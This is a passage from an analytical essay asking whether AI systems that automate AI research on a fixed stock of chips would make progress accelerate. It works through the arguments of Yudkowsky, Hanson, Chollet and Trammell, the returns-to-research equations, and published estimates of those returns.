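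He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If that average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out. The doubling was this slow because a small fraction of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without that delay, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same average. Delays matter in research too, and better software can feed back into it much sooner than a new chip factory can.

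Yudkowsky sorts opinions about AI in the same way. Self-improvement might fizzle out, it might continue at a rate like that of the world economy, or it might explode. He favours the last view. He doesn't offer the reactor as evidence for it, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. He says nobody yet understands the returns to improving AI well enough to calculate them as Enrico Fermi did for neutrons.

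Fixed hardware takes away much of the advantage he describes. A larger model needs more compute, so if each copy needs twice as much, the machine can run half as many. Faster thinking also uses more compute per second. Of his three kinds of improvement, only better algorithms let the machine do more in total. In his explosion scenario, the AI may also buy or steal access to far more hardware. That could help one AI system, but it wouldn't increase the number of chips in the world.

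His evidence from evolution has a similar weakness. He notes that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*. This suggests that gains in intelligence don't always become drastically harder. But brains were growing during that time, so the comparison is weak evidence about how hard it is to improve software on unchanged hardware.

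People also reinvested more than his argument implies. They used better harvests to raise more children, and later paid for schools, libraries and computers, but none of this let them copy or redesign a trained mind.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the difference as an extra feedback loop. In any technology, what researchers already know affects how easily they can learn more. In automated research, better algorithms also make the researchers more capable. Self-improvement is therefore stronger than in an ordinary industry, but progress speeds up only if the two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to expect faster growth than the human record suggests, but he doesn't show that growth would accelerate.

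### Economies that improve themselves

The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Foom Debate, Again* that many new factors have affected growth over the past few million years, but he counts only three sudden and lasting accelerations, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The ability of AI systems to redesign themselves would be one more factor. He considers an explosion unlikely unless the economics of growth gives a reason to think this factor is unusually powerful.

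Three events are a small sample, and Hanson calls the evidence weak. His explanation could also support the other side. He thinks all three events came mainly from better ways to share innovations. Copying a trained AI model is a very good way to share innovations, since every copy has everything the model has learned.

Hanson mostly objects to a more specific prediction, that one small project will improve its AI so quickly that it can take over the world within days or weeks. In a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks how the project could out-innovate everyone else combined. If better software makes it easier to write more software, rival projects benefit too. This is a reasonable objection to one project pulling far ahead, but everyone could still speed up together.

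Hanson has long expected AI to make the economy grow much faster. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's work from the 1990s on an economy in which computers can do skilled human work. Output in that economy would take between a month and a year to double. That growth depends on making more computers, so it could not happen with a fixed number of chips.

Hanson's 2014 post also gives two reasons to expect little from software alone. He argues that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, perhaps thousands, so no single improvement would raise them all. He also argues that good software ideas usually go unused until hardware is cheap enough to run them. The first argument looks weaker now. Hanson thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities, yet AI systems can already carry out research tasks that take skilled people days. The second is a more serious objection here, because on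 fixed hardware such ideas might go unused indefinitely.

### Sciences that improve themselves

AI researcher François Chollet bases a similar objection on the history of science in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). Science already improves itself, because each discovery gives scientists new tools and knowledge. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew roughly tenfold every 50 years. Yet Chollet judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. He concludes that the growing number of scientists has only kept yearly progress about constant.

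Chollet explains this with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random value and takes a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time with the same total effort available, and each picks the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they can make with that effort. On average, the first researcher produces 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246.

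Chollet imagines an AI system that studies AI and uses each discovery to speed up its work. If each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor, their total value approaches a limit, and so does the speed-up. Progress then falls towards zero, because the system's speed levels off while its discoveries keep getting less valuable. He thinks progress could stay linear if computing resources grew exponentially, but they can't do that on fixed hardware.

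The result depends heavily on that constant factor, which Chollet's simulation doesn't clearly support. If the value had kept falling at the rate seen between the first two researchers, the third would have produced about 120 points, less than half the actual figure. Chollet also assumes a finite number of discoveries. He acknowledges that he had no data for the model and that progress could be exponential for a while at the start.

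Whether progress looks linear also depends on the unit of measurement. If researchers halve the computation needed to run a model every year, they may see each year's advance as about equally important, even though the number of copies the same hardware can run doubles every year. The fall in research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors measured is better evidence for Chollet's concern than the appearance of linear progress.

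Yudkowsky answered a later essay by Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He agrees that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear but blames badly run institutions. He also points out that world output has grown exponentially even though it depends on many inputs that might have run short. But the numbers of people, machines and computers were all growing too. We therefore can't infer from world output, or from the history of physics, what a self-improving system would do with a fixed stock of chips.

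Chollet argues in *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* that improving one part of a system soon leaves another part as the bottleneck. Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, says that intelligent agents work around bottlenecks, which is why the economy didn't stop growing when it reached the limits of medieval wheat farming. That is usually a good answer, but the normal way around a shortage of chips is to make more of them, and researchers on fixed hardware can only find ways to need fewer.

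### Copying, speed and shared mistakes

Chollet's 2017 essay gives another reason why science gets harder. As knowledge accumulates, scientists spend longer in education and work in narrower fields. Yudkowsky replies that every new person has to start learning from scratch, while software can be copied along with what it has learned. One training run is enough for a thousand copies of a model. Copying removes much of the need to educate researchers individually, but it doesn't replace the easy discoveries that someone has already made.

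AI researchers may also think faster than people. Yudkowsky imagines researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold. On fixed hardware, running researchers faster would mean running fewer of them, because one copy at ten times the normal speed uses roughly as much compute as ten ordinary copies.

The trade could still be worthwhile, because a fast researcher can build on each result before starting the next project. Yudkowsky recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together over the internet with the help of four chess masters. He thinks their efforts combined badly because human speech is slow. But AI copies could exchange information much faster, and a research programme is easier to divide among thousands of minds than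 a chess move is.

His other example from games is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human. It shows that a machine can quickly surpass knowledge people built up over generations, at least when checking its work takes little computation. Determining who won a game of Go takes almost no computation, whereas an AI researcher may have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

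Large numbers of researchers also duplicate one another's work. Tadepalli allows for this by assuming that twice the research effort may produce less than twice the pace of progress. If the elasticity of pace with respect to effort is 0.7, for example, 1,024 times as much effort makes progress only 128 times as fast. Copies of one model may duplicate more than people do, because they have the same training and tend to try the same ideas first. A shared record of what each copy has tried would reduce the waste.

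Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. A scientist who reviews a colleague's paper may notice an error because the two learned different things. A second copy of the same model is more likely to miss what the first missed. The company could train several different models to check one another, but each training run would use chips that could have run more machine researchers.

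## When does research on fixed hardware speed up, and when does it slow down?

Each gain in software efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers but leaves fewer easy discoveries to make. Progress speeds up if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of the next discovery, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster. The statistician I. J. Good did not consider this growing difficulty when he wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues quote him and reply that diminishing returns could prevent one.

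Economists weigh the two effects with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the technology already reached. Most work on AI uses a version by the economist Charles Jones. In Tadepalli's notation it is

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises.
- *R* is research effort, for example the number of researchers at work.
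- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Doubling it makes progress twice as fast at any given level of technology and effort.
- λ, which lies between zero and one, is the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort. It is below one when researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β, which is above zero, measures how much harder discoveries become as technology advances.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β). If β is one, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate the same researchers achieve. If β is two, each doubling cuts it to a quarter.

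### A research staff that never grows

Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers, no help from AI and no money to hire. *R* is then constant, and the equation has an exact solution:

*A*^β = *A*₀^β + β × δ × *R*^λ × *t*

Here *A*₀ is the starting level and *t* is the time since the start. The right-hand side rises by the same amount every year, so technology eventually passes any given level. But its growth rate falls towards zero, because each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is one, technology gains the same amount each year, like the data centre whose efficiency rose by one unit a year.

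To keep the growth rate steady, the laboratory has to keep expanding. *R*^λ must rise as fast as *A*^β, which means that

λ × growth rate of research effort = β × growth rate of technology

If λ is one and β is three, 2 percent annual growth in technology requires research effort to grow 6 percent a year. Bloom and his co-authors found this pattern in the American economy.

### When the software supplies the researchers

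Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The amount of research they can do is

*R* = *c* × *Z* × *A*^η

The AI researchers run on a fixed amount of compute, *Z*. Software efficiency is *c* × *A*^η, where *c* is a constant, *A* is the level of technology, and η measures how strongly better technology raises efficiency. If η is one, doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much research.

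Putting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate of *A* = δ × (*c* × *Z*)^λ × *A*^(λη−β)

Everything before the last term is constant, so the direction of change depends only on the exponent λη − β. Tadepalli writes the comparison as a ratio, the returns to software research:

*r* = λη / β

As technology improves, the growth rate rises if *r* is above one, stays constant if *r* is exactly one, and falls if *r* is below one. Cunningham and colleagues get the same condition by adding up two feedback loops. The direct effect of existing technology on discovery has a strength of 1 − β, and the effect through better AI researchers has a strength of λ × η. Their sum exceeds one exactly when λη exceeds β. For instance, if β is 0.8 and λ is 0.7, an η of 1 gives a sum of 0.9 and progress slows, while an η of 1.5 gives a sum of 1.25 and progress accelerates.

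The number of chips doesn't appear in *r*. With λ at one, a data centre with twice as many chips completes each doubling in half the time, but its successive doublings get shorter or longer by the same proportion as in the smaller centre. The size of the fixed hardware stock therefore affects how fast the process runs, but whether it accelerates depends on the returns to research.

*r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose researchers have put 1,000 researcher-years into a kind of software so far. If *r* is one, the next 1,000 researcher-years will double its efficiency. If *r* is two, they will quadruple it, and if *r* is a half, they will raise it by about 41 percent.

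Research effort has to be counted cumulatively because today's software reflects all the work that has gone into it so far. A laboratory that doubles its staff doesn't have software twice as good the next morning. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give an example. A system has accumulated 200 units of input and produces 20 units of output. It reinvests a tenth of its output, or two units, so its inputs grow by 1 percent. Once it has 400 units of input, it must produce 40 units of output for its inputs to keep growing at 1 percent. If it produces 48, its inputs grow by 1.2 percent.

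Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η or β separately, but their ratio, *r*, doesn't depend on the unit. When research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Published central estimates range from about 0.8 to 4, which includes values at which research would slow down and values at which it would speed up.

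### How long each doubling takes

Suppose λ is one and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The second doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the first, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it. It therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long, and the same factor relates each later doubling to the one before it.

In the data centre with 10,000 chips, *r* is one if the second saving is twice as hard to find as the first, and about 0.43 if it is five times as hard.

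| Returns (*r*) | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 8.5 months | 3 months | 0.5 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 75 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 14.3 months | 24 months | 57 months | 295 months |

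When *r* is two, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only about 41 months. When *r* is 1.2, they add up to about 110 months. A human staff of constant size that also takes 12 months over the first doubling slows down instead. Even with *r* at two, each of its later doublings takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings take about 75 years. Discoveries get harder at the same rate in both cases, so the difference comes from automation.

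When *r* is 0.8, every doubling takes about 19 percent longer than the last. Efficiency then grows roughly as the fourth power of time, so over a long period, doubling the elapsed time multiplies efficiency by about 16. The growth rate falls from 100 percent in the first year to 29 percent in the eleventh. Research that "fizzles out" in the economists' sense can still transform what a data centre can do, since efficiency is 70 times its starting level after ten years and more than 500 times after 20.

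Growth does not change abruptly as *r* crosses one. Efficiency rises 32-fold in about 56 months with *r* at 1.05 and in about 65 months with *r* at 0.95. Growth eventually accelerates toward infinity in the first case and keeps slowing in the second, but an observer would have trouble telling them apart for several years.

More duplicated work (a lower λ) reduces *r*, because extra researchers achieve less. It also makes any acceleration more gradual for a given *r*. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is still two, the doubling times add up to about 75 months instead of 41.

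### Why the equation reaches infinity

With *r* at two, the fortieth doubling would take about 43 seconds and leave the software roughly a trillion times as efficient as at the start. No laboratory could train and test a new model in 43 seconds. The equation gives such results because it assumes that the same returns continue forever and that no research step has a minimum duration. It also sets no limit on efficiency, though fixed hardware presumably does. We can reject the last doublings and still take the first several seriously.

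In practice, *r* would change. Suppose it is two for the first five doublings, which take just under three years and raise efficiency 32-fold. Discoveries then become much harder, and *r* drops to 0.5. The next three doublings take about 3.6 months, about 7 months, and more than 14 months. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

World population gives a rough idea of how much the pace of acceleration can vary. By the estimates that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. If *r* had been constant, each doubling time would have been the same fraction of the one before. Instead, the fraction varied from about a fifth to two thirds, and growth has since slowed. The three expect any accelerating process to slow eventually, so that its growth follows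 an S-shaped curve.

### Tasks that still need people

When AI systems can do only some of the research, Tadepalli's requirement that skills and efficiency both improve fast enough becomes two conditions.

The model divides research into many tasks, all of which need doing. People can do any of them, while AI systems can do a share that grows as technology improves. Each 1 percent rise in the level of technology raises efficiency by η percent, as before, and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so neglected tasks hold back the rest. Progress accelerates in the long run only if

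λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ) × β

In the long run, growth speeds up if and only if two measures of returns both exceed one. The first is *r*, as before. The second concerns how fast automation spreads, and Tadepalli writes it as λμ / ((1 − σ)β).

Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in the earlier laboratory, which has 100 people and AI systems that do the work of 300 more. With σ at 0.5, the laboratory gets as much done as 300 researchers who could work on any task. Making its AI systems ten times as efficient would raise that only to about 387, and even unlimited efficiency would raise it to no more than 400. The laboratory would then be in much the same position as one with a fixed human staff, and its growth rate would fall.

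Extending AI to more tasks raises this ceiling. If *L* is the number of people and *h* is the share of tasks that only they can do, then

highest possible research effort = *L* / *h*^(1/(1−σ))

With 100 people and σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 400 researchers when people must do half of the tasks, 10,000 when they must do a tenth, and a million when they must do a hundredth. Halving the human share quadruples the ceiling. It doubles once because people can give each remaining task twice as much attention, and again because abundant AI work on the other tasks makes up for part of the shortage of human work.

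Without efficiency gains, the laboratory's research effort would level off as before, even with a higher ceiling, and growth would slow as discoveries got harder.

Research can accelerate in this model without full automation. The human share can keep halving without ever reaching zero, and each halving quadruples the ceiling. Acceleration depends on whether the ceiling rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. If each doubling of cumulative research effort halves the human share, the ceiling rises more than fast enough. If each doubling removes only a tenth of the remaining human work, the ceiling rises by just 23 percent, and people eventually hold research back. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in a model of several linked industries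 if automation advances fast enough.

This depends on the human share continuing to shrink. If people always had to do 1 percent of the tasks, perhaps because the law required it, research effort could never exceed the million-researcher ceiling in the example, and growth would eventually slow. But research effort could first grow to 10,000 times what the 100 people could do alone, which leaves room for a long acceleration.

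Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from the time horizons that the research organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half of the time. Tadepalli calculates from people's completion times on 96 test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. The resulting return on the automation side is 3.45, well above one. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle.

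The 60 percent automation estimate is uncertain. It comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and it falls to about 30 percent if the calculation includes every task longer than one hour. That change alone lowers the return to about 1.4. If tasks also couldn't substitute for one another at all, the return would be about 0.5, too low for acceleration. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they may be easier to automate than deciding which research question to pursue.

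The model makes two simplifications that could bias its result in opposite directions. It leaves out experiments' need for compute, which could slow research. It also treats an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person as just a more efficient system, leaving out anything else that superhuman judgement might add.

### How many researchers can work at once

Both versions of the model assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Duplicated work means that each added researcher speeds up progress by less, but it doesn't limit how fast progress can get. For example, if λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast.

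Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and then probably repeat this several times. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once, might shorten the process later. But at any given moment, there is a limit to how much research effort is useful.

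Trammell therefore adds a second input, parallelization technology, meaning anything that helps people or AI systems divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example. The scarcer of the two inputs sets the amount of effective research. If a data centre can run a million AI researchers but the available parallelization technology can make use of only 10,000, research progresses as though there were 10,000.

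The effect on acceleration depends on how fast the number of usable researchers rises. Suppose *r* is two, so that each doubling of efficiency needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, and that the limit on usable researchers applies from the start.

- If the usable number doubles whenever efficiency doubles, the limit changes nothing. The doubling times still add up to about 41 months.
- If it rises by 60 percent each time, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. Each doubling takes about 88 percent as long as the one before, and they add up to about 103 months.
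- If it rises by 41 percent each time, it only just keeps pace with the growing difficulty. Efficiency doubles every 12 months, however many more researchers the chips could run.

These correspond to Trammell's three cases. In the third, automating research may raise the growth rate once, but it doesn't make growth accelerate indefinitely. If the usable number rose even more slowly, the growth rate would fall.

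Trammell gives two reasons for expecting a limit. One is that some steps in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier ones. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but finishing each one sooner takes something like a faster chip. On fixed hardware the chips never get faster, so researchers can shorten an experiment only by finding methods that need fewer steps in sequence. Reducing the total number of operations doesn't help if the sequence stays just as long.

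Trying every possible model at once wouldn't avoid the problem either. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, so researchers have to learn from one attempt before they choose the next.

The other reason is coordination, since a million AI researchers need a million useful things to do and have to learn from one another's results. Because AI systems are easy to copy and can share records, Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could greatly increase, one time, the number who can usefully work together. A fast-growing population of AI researchers could still reach that higher limit, but it would take longer.

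The limit applies to the number of researchers, not their skill, so AI systems that choose better experiments could speed up research even when extra copies would add nothing. This leaves one way around Trammell's argument, though better judgement can't remove the wait for experiments that still have to run.

Trammell's argument also limits what we can infer about acceleration from past growth rates. If software efficiency has grown more slowly than research effort, research on fixed hardware won't explode in either the standard model or Trammell's. If it has grown faster, the standard model predicts acceleration, but the outcome in Trammell's model also depends on how quickly laboratories learn to use more researchers at once. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint in the past, so past growth rates may be weak evidence about the limit on how many researchers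 a team can use at once, which few teams ever reached.

Almost nobody has measured how many AI agents can usefully work on the same problem at once. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Beyond some group size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much that size can increase.

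## How large are the measured returns to AI software research?

Researchers estimate *r*, the returns to software research, from years when people did the research and the amount of hardware kept growing, because no company has yet handed all of its research to AI systems and stopped adding chips.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

Most estimates of the returns, *r*, divide the continuously compounded growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. If the compute needed for a task halves every nine months, efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year. If the number of researchers doubles once a year, *r* is 1.33, which is above the threshold of one for acceleration.

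Cunningham and colleagues show that the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth equals *r* exactly only while efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. A hiring boom breaks this condition. Suppose *r* is 1.5 and a field's staff has long doubled every two years, so that efficiency doubles every 16 months. If the staff starts doubling every year, efficiency will eventually double every eight months. At first, though, it still doubles every 16, so dividing the two rates gives 0.75 instead of 1.5. AI companies have hired very quickly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so recent estimates may be too low.

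### Chess, vision and language

Published estimates of these returns fall both above and below one. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied chess programs in *Estimating idea production*. Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied language models and computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a broad range in a March 2025 Forethought report, which Davidson and Thomas Houlden narrowed to a single figure in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The most recent estimate is Tadepalli's, from October 2026.

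| Estimate | Evidence | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 on constant hardware |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
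| Tadepalli | Language models and computer vision | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Chess has the only central value below one, but a chess program can't do research, and improving one may be very different from improving a language model. Language models are the most relevant case, and only their range and Forethought's range before its correction for constant hardware are entirely above one in the table.

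Forethought's March report relies most heavily on Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given level of performance halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

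The top of Forethought's range has weaker support. A survey of algorithms of all kinds found a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year on large problems. Over several decades, American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, and dividing 28 by 7 gives four. But most programmers don't design algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of research effort. Forethought advises treating this figure especially cautiously.

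Most of these figures also measure the computation needed to train a model, although the number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can support depends on the computation needed to run one. The two requirements have probably fallen at similar rates, but the evidence on running models covers a much shorter period.

### From 1.4 to 4 and back to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from the vision estimate and adjust it five times.

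| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other work after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Discoveries get harder as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

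Davidson and Houlden's first adjustment doubles the estimate of *r*. They chose two because small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Their fourth adjustment multiplies *r* by nine sixteenths, based on two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI found that it doubled every nine.

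Without the first adjustment, and with the others applied in proportion, *r* would be about 0.6. Whether research speeds up or slows down in this estimate therefore depends on how many extra copies of a model a gain in its abilities is worth, which nobody has measured well.

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three below and above 1.2. They spread the probability evenly across this range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 60 percent of it above one. That share is their estimate of the chance that progress would accelerate, at least initially.

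### A central estimate just above one

Tadepalli combines four measurements of efficiency and compares them with staff growth at leading AI companies, which is about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing each measurement by staff growth shows how much the measurements differ.

| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
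| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on the scale of the model | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The price data get half the weight because they come closest to measuring the cost of running AI researchers. They are corrected for cheaper hardware and cover only openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. The other three measurements get a sixth each. The last gives such a low estimate because it leaves out methods that help mainly in large training runs.

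Together they imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than staff. This gives an *r* of 1.07, which means that each doubling of cumulative research makes the software about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the doubling needed to sustain the pace. If researchers never duplicate work, each doubling of efficiency takes about 2.3 times as long as the one before at the bottom of Tadepalli's range (0.45), and about two thirds as long at the top (2.52).

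The return on the automation side, which must also exceed one, has a central value of 3.45 and a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times to see how often both returns exceed one.

- In 49 percent of draws, both returns exceeded one and research accelerated.
- In 37 percent, only the spread of automation was fast enough.
- In 7 percent, only efficiency grew fast enough.
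- In the remaining 7 percent, neither did.

The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli says the 49 percent is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The model also doesn't cover a world in which AI systems do every research task.

The draws are more useful for showing which measurement matters most, which is the rate of efficiency growth. With the draws ranked by that rate, research accelerated in none of the slowest fifth and in 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent.

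Tadepalli's calibration also divides efficiency gains that partly date back to 2012 by staff growth since late 2022, so the two rates don't come from a single period of steady growth. An *r* of 1.07 is close enough to one that correcting this mismatch could leave it above or below one.

### The compute behind past discoveries

All of these estimates come from years in which both the number of researchers and their computing power grew. If we measure research input only by the number of researchers, we credit them with discoveries they made partly because they could run more experiments.

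Suppose that each year a laboratory's staff doubles, its compute quadruples, and its software efficiency rises 2.8-fold, or 1.5 doublings. Dividing the 1.5 doublings of efficiency by the one doubling of staff gives an *r* of 1.5. But if compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, effort doubles 1.67 times a year and *r* is only 0.9.

Cunningham and colleagues explain why budget shares can serve as these weights. To get the most research for its money, a company divides its budget so that another dollar would bring the same benefit whether spent on salaries or chips. Each input's share of the budget then equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. If the company spends badly, the shares reflect only its managers' beliefs about how much each input contributes.

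Ho and Whitfill made this correction by taking compute to be about two thirds of research spending and to grow 3.7-fold a year. Research effort then grows about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. Tadepalli uses the 3.2-fold figure only as the upper end of a range, because the model concerns AI labour, not experiments. Using it as the central figure would lower Tadepalli's *r* from 1.07 to 0.8.

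Even 0.8 may be too high for fixed hardware. That figure assumes that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs as fast as it adds AI researchers. If experiments kept needing the same compute, only labour, which makes up a third of research effort, would grow, and the same formula would give an *r* of about a quarter.

Staff numbers can also make *r* look too low. Company headcounts include salespeople and lawyers, and the leading companies build on discoveries from elsewhere. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23 percent a year. Using that rate with the same efficiency data would give an *r* of about 4.4. That estimate is probably too high, because it ignores compute and the concentration of frontier work in a few companies. But changing whom to count can affect *r* more than correcting for compute does.

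For comparison, Forethought cites estimates of about seven for computing hardware in general and five for the graphics chips used in AI. So a value well above one would not be unusual for a computing technology, although those estimates may also be too high.

### How much must each better model help?

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each improvement in AI would have to raise research productivity for progress to sustain itself. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

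Their calculation takes three steps.

1. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples. The return to research is therefore one.
2. Epoch AI's data show how a model's score rises with the compute used to train it. If a more efficient algorithm helps as much as more compute, tripling efficiency adds about seven points.
3. Without more chips or people, those seven points must triple research effort to keep the pace steady. That works out at about 15 percent per point.

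Progress would accelerate if each point raised research effort by more than 15 percent. By this standard, replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9 percent per point. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a roughly elevenfold gain.

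Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People may misjudge how much faster they work, and faster engineering doesn't speed up the rest of research by the same amount. But the 9 percent gain per point is an average, and recent models probably help more per point than earlier ones did. If the first 11 points raised productivity by half and the last five supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each of those five would have added about 20 percent.

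The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when it counts gains from everything done to a model after its main training run. Putting that rate into their formula, with research effort still tripling, lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent would be enough. Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on which published growth rate they use.

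METR tested research by AI agents directly by having them try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each further 1 percent increase in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. This suggests that running more copies of a model can stop helping quite soon, but the agents' curve comes from a single run on one small problem, so it is weak evidence about research at a large laboratory.

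### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply that strengthening the loop by a factor of less than two would be enough.

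A lower estimate of how much AI helps could explain much of the difference. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains are 2 to 4 percent per point, which is 3.5 to 7 times too small.

Naam also argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. This fits the falling research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors found elsewhere. Naam still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

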